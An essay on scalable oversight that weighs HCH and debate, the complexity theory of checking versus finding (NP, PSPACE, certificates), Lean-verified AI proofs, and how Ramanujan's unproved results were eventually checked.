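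Harth used a toy model to make this more precise. Suppose every question *q* has a difficulty *d*(*q*), and Hannah's understanding of it is a number *y*. She solves the question once *y* is at least *d*(*q*). We want to know how much *y* goes up when she receives the answer to a subquestion.

It could go up by a fixed fraction of the difficulty, *c* · *d*(*q*). She would then need about 1/*c* subquestions however hard the problem was, and HCH would have no limit. Harth found this absurd. If you want to write 1/(*a* + *bi*) as an ordinary complex number, asking how to make the denominator real gets you almost all the way. For the exercise about R<sup>7</sup>, asking what "nilpotent" means is a small step. If you want to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, asking what mathematicians have proved about the gaps between primes gets you almost nowhere. (This last problem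 is Goldbach's conjecture, although Harth called it the twin prime conjecture.)

So he supposed instead that each answer adds a fixed fraction *c* of what Hannah already understands. If *f*(*t*) is her understanding after *t* questions, then

*f*(*t*) = *f*(*t* − 1) + *c* · *f*(*t* − 1),

and if she starts from 1, this gives *f*(*t*) = (1 + *c*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that *c* is 0.1 and Hannah has time for 30 questions. Her understanding at the end is 1.1<sup>30</sup>, or about 17. The person with a hundred years may spend only seconds on each question, so suppose, as Harth did, that she gets a thousandth as much out of each one. Her *c* is then 0.0001, and after 30 questions her understanding has grown by only about 0.3%. She catches up with Hannah after about 28,600 questions, and after a million her understanding is about 3 × 10<sup>43</sup>.

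More copies don't help Hannah here. With perfect answers from the copies she consults, she can solve problems up to a difficulty of about 17, and her copies can solve the same problems for her. But even with perfect answers, her hour runs out before she can solve a problem of difficulty 18.

The model is crude, and Harth acknowledged that real progress is uneven. The result is also extremely sensitive to *c*, which he didn't try to estimate. If each answer doubled Hannah's understanding, 30 questions would multiply it by about a billion. The model gives a reason to think that HCH has a ceiling, but we can't use it to determine whether that ceiling is below Ramanujan's ability or far above it.

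Hannah could try asking a copy which question to ask next. Harth doubted that this would help much, since choosing the perfect question should be about as hard as solving the problem, and the copy would herself have to alternate between questions and answers. He cited his experience of writing the series, where he started with bad subproblems and only learned they were bad by writing posts about them. He also pointed out that people wouldn't get stuck if finding the next useful subproblem were always easy. This evidence is mostly one person's introspection, but anyone who has worked on a hard problem will probably recognise the experience.

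Debate avoids the alternating problem because the debaters can present the best subquestions from the start, so the judge doesn't have to discover through trial and error that the bishop matters.

### The translation problem

Harth's other difficulty for HCH, which he called the translation problem, is that copies of Hannah can share what they have learned only by writing it down. If a subtree does 1,000 hours of work for Hannah, she has only read its message and hasn't done the 1,000 hours of thinking herself.

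Messages lose information in both directions. A copy may find something that matters more to the whole problem than the question she received, but not mention it because nobody asked and she doesn't know what the whole problem is. When Hannah wants advice halfway through her hour, asking "How should I think about this?" is no longer enough. She has to explain everything she has worked out so far, which takes time and makes the task less independent of the others.

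Messages are also a poor way to pass on skills. Nobody can acquire a grandmaster's sense of a chess position by reading a page about chess, because that takes thousands of examples. Many of the abilities we call intuition are learned the same way. Even if one copy of Hannah acquired Ramanujan's feel for continued fractions, she couldn't send it to the others.

A judge in a debate can't pick up such skills in an hour either. Harth considered this the only part of his case against HCH that also applies to debate. The problem is less serious for a judge if Harth is right that following arguments takes only a bounded set of skills.

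### Could a better tree manage?

One way to get more alternation is to have each copy continue where another left off. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a chain of workers who each have 15 minutes and leave notes for the next. HCH can imitate this, since Hannah can send a copy the problem with her notes and ask the copy to carry on. This deals with the alternating problem, but only by relying more heavily on translation. In the toy model, each copy multiplies her starting understanding by about 17, so the chain makes progress as long as the notes preserve more than about 6 per cent of what the last copy understood. But the notes have to be short enough to read in the time available, so the share they preserve should fall as the amount to understand grows.

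In Christiano's stronger version of HCH, Hannah can send follow-up questions to a copy who has already worked on part of the problem, or tell another copy how to reach that one. Harth thought this would help with missing context but not much else. It is also hard to do with real people, because nobody can save a person's state of mind and return to it later. Ought gets around this by having different workers answer at different times from the same written record, so anything an earlier worker knew but didn't write down is lost.

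Another of Ought's proposals deals more directly with bad early questions. Every workspace (the page on which a worker sees a question, her notes and the replies) stays open after she has answered. Later workers can improve any part of it, and whenever an answer changes, the system marks the workspaces that relied on it for review. Workers can therefore revise how the problem is split as often as needed. But each worker still sees only one workspace, so it's unclear who would notice that the whole approach was wrong. Ought suggests letting workers call up the entire tree as data and ask questions about it, but admits that reasoning about a large computation in small pieces may be as hard as solving the original problem in small pieces.

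A larger budget for HCH can mean more copies or more time for each copy. Adding copies still leaves Hannah with only an hour. Giving each copy more time is far more effective, at least in the toy model, where ten hours and 300 questions would raise her understanding from 17 to about 2.6 trillion. But the point is to keep tasks short. Ought rejects even pausing a worker's clock while she waits for replies, because the extra thinking time would break one of the project's main constraints.

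That leaves exhaustive search through every way of splitting the problem, which Harth ruled out for Shlegeris's reason, that no trained model could imitate it. He tentatively concluded that HCH would not be superintelligent. He was more hopeful about debate. He put the chance that it would not fail because of a fundamental problem at something like 80 per cent, though he said this figure was inflated by the chance that practical problems would make it fail first.

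Shah, reviewing Harth's argument, wasn't convinced that search should be ruled out. Iterated amplification is supposed to approximate an enormous tree of people, perhaps 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) of them. If each person consults two others and each new model imitates the previous system perfectly, this takes only 99 rounds of training. Shah guessed that imperfect imitation might multiply that number by 100. He didn't expect reasoning on that scale, or even with a billion people, to look anything like one person's thinking.

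Shah is right that Harth's comparison with a single thinker may be misleading for a tree as big as his. But the number of people a search needs grows very quickly with the number of questions. If Hannah had to choose ten questions in a row, with a thousand candidates each time, there would be 10<sup>30</sup> sequences to try, one for every person in the tree. Real problems can need far more than ten good questions. The search is also useful only if Hannah can recognise a good argument when one of her copies finds it, so she needs the same ability to check arguments as the judge in a debate.

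## When is checking a claim easier than finding it?

A judge saves time by checking someone else's argument only if checking it is faster than finding it, as when an argument took years to find but takes minutes to check. Computer scientists can define exactly which problems have answers that are quick to check, but they haven't proved that any of these problems has answers that are slow to find.

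### Certificates

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2<sup>67</sup> − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Mathematicians had known since 1876 that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 wasn't prime, because Édouard Lucas had a test that can show that a number has factors without finding them. Cole reportedly said that finding the factors took him three years of Sundays. You can check them by multiplying them with pencil and paper and comparing the result with the original number. Several people could split the multiplication, as they could for 83 times 97.

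Suppose you looked for the factors by trying candidates one at a time. Any prime factor of 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 must be 1 more than a multiple of 134, which rules out most numbers, but 193,707,721 is still the 1,445,580th candidate. Cole had better methods and still needed years. The gap between finding and checking is enormous for larger numbers, such as the product of two 1,000-digit primes, an example the applied mathematician John D. Cook gives in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024). Checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that.

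Cole's factors are a certificate, which is a piece of information that lets someone confirm a claim by a routine check. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a checking procedure *V* and a polynomial *p* such that, for every input *x* of length *n*:

- if the correct answer is yes, *V* accepts *x* together with some certificate of length at most *p*(*n*);
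- if the correct answer is no, *V* rejects *x* together with any certificate at all.

The second condition prevents a liar from getting *V* to accept a false yes. *V* must also run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. For example, "Does *N* have a factor between 2 and *k*?" is in NP because the factor can serve as the certificate, and *V* only has to check its size and do one division.

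P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because *V* can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but cannot be found quickly. Nobody has proved this, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for settling the question, still lists it as unsolved.

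A proof that P is not NP wouldn't show that factoring is hard, because factoring could be easy even if other problems in NP are hard. The proof would also be about the hardest inputs as they get longer, so it wouldn't imply anything about a single number like 2<sup>67</sup> − 1. For now, the main reason to think factoring is hard is that many clever people have failed to find a fast method.

Experts can be wrong about how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most experts had assumed was true. It holds that any method for 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once when each can be met in three ways. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points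 out that the new method is still slower than polynomial time, so it doesn't show that P equals NP. But if the proof is right, the gap between finding and checking is smaller for 3-SAT than almost anyone thought.

### What an opponent adds

A certificate is a single message from someone who wants the judge to accept a claim. In a debate, the judge also hears from someone who wants her to reject it, which seems to let her decide more questions. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play optimally, a judge who runs in polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes all of NP, because a computer can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory.

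A small game shows where the extra power comes from. Alice chooses whether *a* is true or false, then Bob chooses *b*, and then Alice chooses *c*. Alice wins if at least one of *a* and *b* is true and *c* has the same value as *b*. She claims she can win whatever Bob does, and she is right because she can make *a* true and then copy Bob. If she made *a* false, Bob could win by making *b* false.

Here Alice can write down her whole strategy for the judge to check. But suppose the game has 100 letters and more complicated conditions, with Alice and Bob taking turns. Bob makes 50 choices, so a full strategy may need to cover over a quadrillion (2<sup>50</sup>) sequences of choices. Some strategies have a short description, as "copy Bob" does, but nobody knows how to give a short certificate for every game of this kind. In a debate Alice doesn't need one, because she and Bob just play the game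 once, with Bob making the choices he thinks will hurt her most. The judge then puts the 100 values into the conditions and sees who won.

"Optimal" means that each debater finds a winning choice whenever there is one, even if finding it would take more computing than anyone could ever do. Real debaters will sometimes miss one, so Alice may lose when she is right or win when she is wrong. She may also give an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with an error that neither side can efficiently locate. The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on the last step. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, or even larger than P, so computer scientists also believe in the extra power of debate without a proof.

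### Claims that are hard to check

If Cole had announced only that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 has a nine-digit factor, his audience would have had to look for it themselves. A claim without a supporting argument leaves the checker to find the proof.

OpenAI put most physicists and mathematicians in that position in October 2026. It announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical footing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The proof may be good, but anyone outside the committee who wanted to check the claim then would have had to prove it from scratch.

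Other claims have no known short certificate, however helpful the person making them is. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data can check that length by adding up the distances. But proving that no round trip is shorter means ruling out every other route. According to Eurasia Review, researchers had shown by June 2003 that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units too long. It took until May 2004 to close that gap and prove that his route was the shortest, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

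For most purposes the June result was good enough, since 69 units is less than a hundredth of one per cent of the trip. A checker who can't confirm that an answer is the best possible may still be able to confirm that it is close. But claims of the form "no route is shorter than this" may not always have short certificates, and a proof that they don't would also prove that P is not NP.

"This program has no bugs" is the same kind of claim. One input that crashes the program proves that it has a bug, but no single input proves that it has none. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large codebase but have a much easier time deciding whether something is a bug once somebody points it out. He therefore suggests having a second model point out possible bugs. Debate uses Bob in the same way, but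 if Bob reports no bugs, the judge learns only that he didn't find any.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that checking isn't easier than finding in general. He thinks people get the opposite impression from problems in NP. These problems are a misleading sample because a problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check.

His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. You could write a few lines of code that go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. To find out whether this program halts, you would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

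Critics replied that the comparison is unfair because the writer can pick any program, while the checker has to deal with whatever she is given. A checker who is allowed to refuse can ask for a different program. The critics made the same point with the example of asking someone to build a pile of sand at least six inches tall. If the pile is barely tall enough, you may need precise instruments and a decision about what counts as its height, or you can ask for a taller pile.

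This is a good reply for debate, where Alice loses if she can't defend her answer. But a checker who accepts only programs that are easy to check will reject many good ones. Rejecting a program also doesn't help when the question is about that particular program, such as whether the software already running a factory will freeze.

In his later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth uses goods in his own house, rather than programs, to argue that checking can be hard. Buyers can easily miss what is wrong with a refrigerator or a keyboard, and if they can't tell good work from bad, paying someone else won't get them good work. He thinks people could delegate almost anything if checking solutions were generally easy, a view he attributes to Paul Christiano.

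Critics said he had changed the subject, because checking can be easier than finding and still be hard. Failing to notice a flaw in your refrigerator doesn't mean you could have built a better one with less effort than it would have taken to notice the flaw. Others objected that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem until someone has defined what makes a refrigerator good, so NP has little to do with it.

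That last objection seems right, but it makes supervising AI systems even harder. Suppose you pay a contractor to write part of an app. You can use software to prove that the code matches a formal description of what it should do. But writing that description may take as much work as writing the code, and you may not be able to describe what you want precisely enough. Sceptics add that people can easily delegate whatever is easy to check, but that this won't cover everything they care about.

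The critics are right that "easier" doesn't mean "easy", and the reply to the Ramanujan objection needs checking to be close to easy. If an argument takes a thousand years to find and fifty to check, checking is 20 times easier, but the judge still can't do it. However, she only needs to check the arguments that debaters give her, so she doesn't need a method that works for every claim of a given kind. For any program that halts, a complete record of its run proves that it halts, but the record may be far too long for anyone to read. If a program never halts, there may be no proof of that at all.

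### Making claims easier to check

Whether a claim is easy to check also depends on what people have done beforehand. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, begins with tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes many attempts to solve and a glance to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but anybody can quickly see whether the site works. (Seeing that a site works doesn't tell you that it is secure, which is again a claim about the absence of flaws.)

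Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, an example from Wei's post that NOTA6 (2026) summarises in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*. A scientific hypothesis may take minutes to propose and years to test. But preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem in mathematics easy to mark, and thorough tests make code easier to check. Supporting arguments can help in the same way. Harth's seven claims about R<sup>7</sup> took work to write, but they turned a hard exercise into a few short checks.

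Wei's "verifier's law" is that training an AI to do a task is easy in proportion to how easily people or programs can check the results. He lists five things that make checking easy:

- there is an objectively right answer;
- each check takes only seconds;
- many answers can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the answer;
- the check can rank answers as better or worse, beyond passing or failing them.

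These conditions are for training, which may involve millions of checks. A judge settling one important question can do without several of the conditions. She can spend a week on it, and she doesn't need a ranking if she only wants to know whether a proof is correct. So some claims that are poorly suited to training could still work in a debate.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics fits Wei's law well, particularly since AI systems began writing proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small section of code called the kernel checks each proof using basic logical axioms. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on how they found it.

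Without Lean, someone has to read a proof to check it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten other long-standing problems that August, it supplied Lean proofs of all ten. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no instances of "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean.

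A much larger release followed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, or roughly 156 if each family has one main result. The rest had only ordinary written proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of these could contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

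Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), it also revised fourteen more, in some cases to repair proofs. A wrong sign is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. But a reader who checked only the two dependent papers and took the first for granted might have found nothing wrong. When people divide up the checking of an argument, they need to make sure someone checks each part that the conclusion depends on.

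Outside mathematicians have read some of the manuscripts, but there is no sign that anyone has gone through all of them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the figure of 42 per cent in late November. It quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the majority without Lean proofs. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of their own favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop.

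Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that the model had failed to solve, out of the about 4,000 it was given. Those failures don't affect whether a result with a Lean proof is true. They matter more for a written proof that nobody has checked, because knowing how often the model produces a convincing but wrong proof would help a reader judge how far to trust it.

A Lean proof certifies only what is in the Lean files. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that govern fluids, as a paper with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem but the paper contains something different. OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. Anyone who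 learned the argument from the paper would have been wrong to think that Lean had checked it.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The most striking case so far is the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely tied to the distribution of the primes. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note with it but no conventional proof, which would have been too long for anyone to check.

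The next day the organisations behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which specialists had already vetted. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Lean has had bugs, but separate programs are unlikely to share the same one. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have interfered. The check therefore didn't depend on trusting Alpöge or Claude.

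Sutherland ran his own checks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one checker accepted the proof in just under 28 minutes and another in just over three. By Alpöge's account, the serious work of finding the proof took from 6 October to 15 November, after more than 150 years in which nobody had succeeded. The code is in 175,187 files averaging about 99 lines each. In principle, a different person could check each file while assuming the others' results, which is very close to what Ought meant by factored cognition.

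Alpöge describes the discovery in the letter that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He writes that he steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. One step required a chain of constructions, and Claude suggested that for a sum of length *X* the chain should have length √*X*. Alpöge thought this would astonish other mathematicians, and his only explanation in that passage was to ask what else it could be. In Shah's story, Ramanujan gave about as little explanation for his answer. Alpöge also admits that he published the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it, but the checkers could confirm it whether or not he understood it or knew how Claude thought of √*X*.

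## How were Ramanujan's unexplained results checked?

Ramanujan left thousands of claims, mostly formulas, and rarely included proofs. Other mathematicians spent about a century working out which were true. His case is a good test of the reply because we know roughly how they checked his results and how much work it took.

### The house in Louvain

The story Shah was retelling comes from Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, another Indian student at Cambridge. Early in the First World War, he found a puzzle in a magazine he was looking through in Ramanujan's room while Ramanujan cooked lunch. Bhāvanā's *Timeless Geniuses, Celestial Clocks and Continued Fractions* traces it to the December 1914 issue of the Strand Magazine. The puzzle is about a house on a long street in Louvain, Belgium, where the house numbers below it add up to the same total as those above it. In the version given in *On Ramanujan,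 continued fractions and an interesting street number*, the house number is between 50 and 500.

Mahalanobis solved the puzzle in a few minutes by trial and error. When he read it out, Ramanujan kept stirring his pan and dictated a continued fraction that gave the answer for this street and for longer and longer ones.

Call the house number *x* and the number of houses *n*. The numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so the houses below *x* add up to *x*(*x* − 1)/2 and those above it to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 − *x*(*x* + 1)/2. If the two totals are equal, then

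*x*<sup>2</sup> = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 turns the right-hand side into 4*n*<sup>2</sup> + 4*n* + 1, which is (2*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup>. So

(2*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 8*x*<sup>2</sup> = 1.

Mathematicians call this a Pell equation. If *a* stands for 2*n* + 1, the smallest solutions (*a*, *x*) in positive whole numbers are (3, 1), (17, 6), (99, 35) and (577, 204). The last solution gives a street of 288 houses and house number 204.

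You can check this answer without knowing any of that. The numbers from 1 to 203 add up to 20,706, and so do the numbers from 205 to 288.

To check that 204 is the only answer between 50 and 500, you test whether 8*x*<sup>2</sup> + 1 is a perfect square for each of the 449 numbers in that range. You could give one number each to 449 people who had never heard of the puzzle.

Ramanujan's claim covered every possible street, so no amount of trial and error can confirm it. That takes a proof. If (*a*, *x*) is a solution, then so is (3*a* + 8*x*, *a* + 3*x*), because

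(3*a* + 8*x*)<sup>2</sup> − 8(*a* + 3*x*)<sup>2</sup> = *a*<sup>2</sup> − 8*x*<sup>2</sup>.

This rule takes you from (3, 1) to (17, 6), then to (99, 35), and so on. Running it backwards shows that it doesn't miss any solutions. The reverse step turns (*a*, *x*) into (3*a* − 8*x*, 3*x* − *a*), which is a solution in smaller positive numbers whenever *x* is more than 1. Positive whole numbers can't keep shrinking forever, so every solution eventually leads back to (3, 1). The next house number after 204 is therefore 1,189. A judge who remembers school algebra can check all of this.

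The continued fraction comes from the square root of 8:

√8 = 2 + 1/(1 + 1/(4 + 1/(1 + 1/(4 + …)))).

If you stop after each step, you get 2, 3, 14/5, 17/6, 82/29, 99/35, 478/169 and 577/204. Every second fraction gives a solution, with *a* on top and *x* below. The blog Flying Colours Maths solves the puzzle this way. It also claims that the square of the top number always differs by 1 from eight times the square of the bottom number. That is false for 14/5, which gives 196 and 200, but the answer doesn't depend on this claim.

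Nobody knows which continued fraction Ramanujan dictated. Mahalanobis remembered that each successive term was a solution, which fits 6 − 1/(6 − 1/(6 − …)) better. Its successive values are 6, 35/6, 204/35 and 1,189/204, and their numerators are the house numbers. Both fractions work, but the claim that the answer is a continued fraction is too vague to check until somebody writes the fraction down.

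### The letters to Hardy

Ramanujan was a clerk in Madras when he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in January 1913. He sent Hardy about 120 results in two letters (Berndt, 1985, *Ramanujan’s Notebooks*). Hardy and his colleague J. E. Littlewood spent an evening on the first letter. Some of the results were false and others were well known, but many were new and true.

Hardy asked for proofs. Ramanujan answered that Hardy would send him to the lunatic asylum if he explained his methods, since they implied that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … = −1/12. (Mathematicians can now give that equation a sensible meaning, but not as an ordinary sum.) He asked Hardy to verify the results instead, and wrote that if they agreed with Hardy's own, Hardy should at least grant that there might be some truth in the methods. So Ramanujan proposed judging his results separately from how he found them, although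 he also hoped the results would be evidence for the methods.

Wolfram points out in *Who Was Ramanujan?* that a computer can now check formulas like these numerically. A numerical match is often good evidence, but it can mislead. In a 1914 paper, Ramanujan gave examples of numbers that are almost whole, such as *e*<sup>π√58</sup>, which is about 24,591,257,751.9999998. Rounded to six decimal places, it looks like a whole number.

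One of the formulas in the first letter was wrong in a way that was hard to notice. It concerns the numbers 2, 4, 8, 14, 24, 40 and so on, which are the coefficients of *x*, *x*<sup>2</sup>, *x*<sup>3</sup> and so on when you write 1/(1 − 2*x* + 2*x*<sup>4</sup> − 2*x*<sup>9</sup> + …) as a series. Ramanujan claimed that the *n*th number is the whole number nearest to

(1/4*n*) × (cosh π√*n* − (sinh π√*n*)/(π√*n*)),

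where cosh and sinh are two functions that you can find on a scientific calculator. This gives the right answer for every *n* from 1 to 19. For *n* = 20 it gives about 7,336.52, which rounds to 7,337, but the correct number is 7,336. You can tell that 7,337 is wrong without working out the right answer, because each number in the list is twice a combination of earlier ones and so must be even.

In a debate, Bob could have refuted the formula with the single case *n* = 20. In his obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan*, Hardy (1921) called the claim "quite untrue" but extremely interesting. He later said it led to his joint work with Ramanujan on partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum of smaller ones.

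Ramanujan's most ambitious claim was a formula for the number of primes below any given number, with what he called a negligible error. It amounts to an approximation that Bernhard Riemann had found in the 1850s. For 1,000 it gives about 168.4, against a true count of 168, and for a million it gives about 78,527, against a true count of 78,498. The exact count includes a correction for each complex zero of the zeta function, and Hardy wrote that Ramanujan's theory was what would be true if there were no such zeros. Hardy thought mathematicians could sometimes be careless about rigour without much danger, but not in this field. Ramanujan's proofs were invalid, as Hardy had expected, but many of the results were also false.

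Most of his mistakes were of this kind. A reply to *What did Ramanujan get wrong?* (StanOverflow, 2017) quoted Berndt's view that Ramanujan's unrigorous methods led him astray mainly in analytic number theory, which includes the counting of primes. Ramanujan thought his approximations there were much more accurate than they were.

### Proving the notebooks

Ramanujan recorded most of his early results in notebooks between about 1903 and his departure for England in 1914. He gave very few proofs. Paper was expensive, so he worked on a slate and copied out the results. His model was a textbook that listed thousands of theorems with little or no proof.

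After Ramanujan died in 1920, Hardy spent three or four months working hard on a single chapter of Ramanujan's notebooks. The mathematician George Pólya borrowed Hardy's copy in 1925 and returned it a couple of days later in something like panic, saying that if he kept it he would go on trying to verify the formulas and never prove anything of his own again. In 1929 G. N. Watson and B. M. Wilson set out to edit the notebooks, expecting to need five years. They never finished, because Wilson died in 1935 and Watson lost interest a few years later. A photographic copy came out in Bombay in 1957 without commentary.

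Bruce Berndt, of the University of Illinois, finally did most of the checking. In 1974 he noticed that a theorem of his own proved some of Ramanujan's formulas. He says in *Fifty Golden Years with Ramanujan* (Dixit, 2024) that when he looked at the notebooks, he found a couple of other results he could prove and a few thousand that he couldn't. He started with the 87 results in one chapter, which took him over a year. Ronald Evans, a former student of his, proved three that he couldn't. Berndt then went through the rest, with help from Watson's and Wilson's notes, many of his students, and experts he called when he got stuck. The proofs, or references to published proofs, fill five volumes that appeared between 1985 and 1998.

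In 1976 George Andrews found a "lost notebook" in a Cambridge library, with about 650 more results from the end of Ramanujan's life. He and Berndt wrote five volumes on those too, the last published in 2018. Berndt says that essentially everything in the notebooks now has a proof.

People could easily divide the work, since one person could prove a formula in Chapter 8 while another worked on Chapter 14. But proving a single formula could be an enormous task. The project is therefore evidence that people can check a large body of claims a piece at a time, but not that someone could check each piece in 15 minutes.

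Even the number of results is uncertain. Berndt counted 3,254 in the original notebooks, but he said in a 2001 interview (Rao, *Prof. Bruce C. Berndt*) that this wasn't an official count. For instance, if Ramanujan listed five examples of a theorem, Berndt counted them as one result. The discussion that StanOverflow started gives a figure of nearly 3,900. A reply to Aidan Rocke's *Percentage of Ramanujan's conjectures that were proven correct* (2018) quotes an interview with Berndt that gives 3,542, which is probably a slip, since it has the same digits as 3,254 in a different order.

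In the same interview Berndt guessed that there were "maybe five or ten" serious mistakes, or at most about 0.3 per cent of the entries. That rate is very low, but it depends partly on how generously you read the entries. Ramanujan seldom stated the conditions under which a formula holds, and he used one notation for several things. For example, he wrote Σ1/*x* for at least three quantities. When *x* is 2.5, they equal 1.50, 1.68 and 1.49, so an equation that is true of one can be false of another. Berndt says that several theorems look wrong until you interpret them properly, and that he couldn't work out what a few entries meant.

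Looking for a reading that makes an entry true is sensible if you want to recover good mathematics from Ramanujan's notes. A judge shouldn't do the same for a debater, because if Alice can change what her claim means whenever Bob attacks it, he can never refute it.

### Proofs that used new mathematics

One of Ramanujan's best-known results is about writing a whole number as a sum. There are five ways to write 9 using numbers that differ by at least 2: 9, 8 + 1, 7 + 2, 6 + 3 and 5 + 3 + 1. There are also five ways to write 9 using only numbers that leave a remainder of 1 or 4 when divided by 5, with repeats allowed. One of these is 4 + 4 + 1. One of the Rogers–Ramanujan identities implies that the two counts agree for every whole number. Ramanujan found these identities in India but had no proof of them. Several years later he came across a proof in an old paper by L. J. Rogers.

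In other cases Ramanujan had an argument, but it didn't work. Berndt mentions a deep formula in Chapter 3 whose "proof" isn't valid for any of the examples Ramanujan gave. The formula is correct, and Berndt thinks it would have been a sad loss if someone had told Ramanujan to omit it because his proof was bad. Berndt also describes a group of results that Ramanujan seems to have found by manipulating divergent series, which have no ordinary sum. To prove them, you work with the same series where they converge and then extend the result, using just one concept that Ramanujan didn't know.

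Berndt had more trouble with Ramanujan's modular equations. A modular equation of degree n, where n is a whole number, relates two numbers when a certain ratio of integrals for one is n times the same ratio for the other. From degree seven upwards, Berndt spent many hours looking for proofs that used methods Ramanujan might have known, but couldn't find any. He had to use the theory of modular forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry. A modular form has infinitely many coefficients, but if two forms of the same kind agree in enough of the first ones, they agree in all of them. So you can often prove an identity between modular forms by checking a finite list of numbers.

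This method works only if you already know the identity. It can confirm a formula that Ramanujan wrote down, but it gives little idea of how anyone could have thought of it. Berndt told Dixit that he still has no clue how Ramanujan argued in these cases, which he called "a huge mystery", but that he is sure the equations are true.

A conjecture that Ramanujan published in 1916 needed much more new mathematics. If you multiply out

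*x*(1 − *x*)<sup>24</sup>(1 − *x*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>24</sup>(1 − *x*<sup>3</sup>)<sup>24</sup>…,

the coefficients begin 1, −24, 252, −1,472, 4,830. Ramanujan called the *n*th coefficient τ(*n*) and conjectured that, for every prime *p*, the size of τ(*p*) is at most 2*p*<sup>11/2</sup>. For *p* = 2 the limit is about 90.5, and the coefficient is −24. You can test any prime you like by arithmetic, but a proof for all of them had to wait for Pierre Deligne in 1974. Deligne deduced it from his proof of the last of the Weil conjectures, which André Weil didn't state until 1949. The proof also relied on a kind of geometry that Alexander Grothendieck and others had developed after that.

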